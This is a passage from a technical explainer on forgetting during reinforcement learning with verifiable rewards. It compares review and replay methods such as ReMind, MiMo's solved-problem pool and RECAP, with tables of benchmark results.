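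A 2% share of review raised the average by 3.81 points. Larger shares did worse, perhaps because review displaced new problems. Three more runs at 2% all scored between 64.16 and 64.21, so the lower scores at 4% and 10% may not be due to chance. Returning problems to the queue after they had passed review didn't help either (63.78).

However, protecting solved problems may not be the main reason for the improvement. Repeating random earlier problems, whether or not the model had solved them, produced 70% of the improvement. Reviews also led to very little correction, since only 434 of the run's roughly 115,000 groups were review groups with a wrong answer.

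The GRPO run used for comparison may also have scored low by chance. Two of the eight tests, WeMath and MathVision, account for 58% of the improvement. GRPO scored 56.57% on WeMath, while six of the seven other methods that Qin and colleagues compared scored at least 62% without any review. They repeated the ReMind run but not the GRPO run, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. ReMind added only 1.54 points to a stronger baseline that already favored problems of medium difficulty.

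In a follow-up, Qin and colleagues retested problems that had passed review by step 200. The ReMind model failed at least one of 16 attempts on 11.5% of them, compared with 15.3% for a model trained by GRPO alone. But this test has a different bias, which favors the ReMind model, because they chose problems that model had solved repeatedly.

Xiaomi's developers had already used a simpler kind of review for a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. According to their report, *MiMo* (2025), they kept a pool of problems that the model had solved on every attempt and drew from it with a probability of 10%. They wanted to save time, because the DAPO filter was discarding more and more solved problems after the model had answered them. Removing those problems entirely had made training unstable, and drawing some from the pool fixed this.

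The report doesn't compare scores with and without the pool, so it doesn't show how much forgetting the pool prevented. The pool also contained few very easy mathematics problems. Before RLVR began, the developers had removed every problem that the model solved more than 90% of the time, about half of the original set. The model's MATH500 score still rose from 93.0% to 95.8% during RLVR.

### Which problems the models lose

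Qin and colleagues also tested 700 problems 64 times each before and after training, which shows whether the losses fall on easy problems. The "worse" columns give the share of problems whose success rate was lower after training.

| Success rate before training | Problems | Average before | After GRPO | After ReMind | Worse after GRPO | Worse after ReMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 240 | 0.0% | 10.1% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
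| Up to 10% | 137 | 4.7% | 44.3% | 47.9% | 24.1% | 16.8% |
| 10–30% | 100 | 18.7% | 63.0% | 68.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| 30–50% | 55 | 40.3% | 69.9% | 76.3% | 21.8% | 14.5% |
| 50–70% | 43 | 59.1% | 83.5% | 90.2% | 16.3% | 9.3% |
| 70–90% | 38 | 80.6% | 85.9% | 88.3% | 21.1% | 18.4% |
| Over 90% | 87 | 98.1% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 12.6% | 13.8% |

After GRPO on hard problems, the easiest group lost only 0.3 points on average, so ReMind had little loss to prevent there. Losses were most common among problems that the model had rarely solved before training. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern with Qwen2.5-3B, whose unrecovered loss on mathematics and code was largest for problems it had initially solved 10% to 25% of the time.

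Results on MATH500 also suggest that RLVR seldom damages school-level mathematics. Li, Xu and colleagues found that DeepScaleR-1.5B, a small reasoning model trained with RLVR, went from right to wrong on 12 of the 500 questions and from wrong to right on 51. Llama's collapse on easy Countdown problems under a strict curriculum therefore looks unusual. In that case, the curriculum had removed the easy problems from the training data entirely.

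### Replaying general data

Reviewing problems from the training set can't directly protect skills that the set doesn't cover. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied such skills in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another model that accepts images. The model was trained on visual reasoning problems, either alone or mixed with data on finding objects and reading text in pictures. The paper's method, RECAP, also adjusts the weight of each training objective during training.

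RECAP compares the average loss on each objective k over two successive windows of training steps. The ratio of the earlier average to the later one is c_k, which is above 1 if the loss has been falling. A second number, i_k, measures how much the loss fluctuates. With K objectives, the weight of each is

$$\lambda_k = \frac{K\, e^{(c_k + i_k)/T}}{\sum_j e^{(c_j + i_j)/T}}, \qquad T = 5.$$

An objective that the model has finished learning, such as using the right answer format, has c near 1 and i near 0, so its weight declines relative to the others.

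| Training | Marking objects (LISA) | Reading text (OCRBench v2) | MMMU-Pro | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.13 | 39.49 | 25.55 | 26.29 |
| Reasoning problems only | 57.58 | 38.55 | 33.87 | 40.74 |
| Equal replay, fixed weights | 65.18 | 38.06 | 31.91 | 36.07 |
| RECAP | 67.24 | 39.72 | 34.15 | 40.83 |

Training on reasoning alone lowered the score for marking objects in images by 7.55 points, and equal replay fully restored it. The replayed data included practice at locating objects, which is nearly the skill the test measures. Replay was less reliable for reading text. The model scored slightly lower with equal replay than with none, even though the replayed data included text in images.

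Equal replay also reduced the gains on the two reasoning tests, MMMU-Pro and MathVerse, by about 2 and 5 points. With RECAP, the model kept those gains and its ability to mark objects. It is surprising that the weights could make so much difference. Later in training, the reasoning objective had a fluctuation score of about 0.3, compared with zero for answer format. If c was near 1 for both, the formula gave the reasoning objective only 6% more weight. The weights could differ more early in training, when some objectives improved up to three times as fast as others. Repeating the run with fixed weights would show how much of RECAP's advantage over equal replay comes from the weighting.
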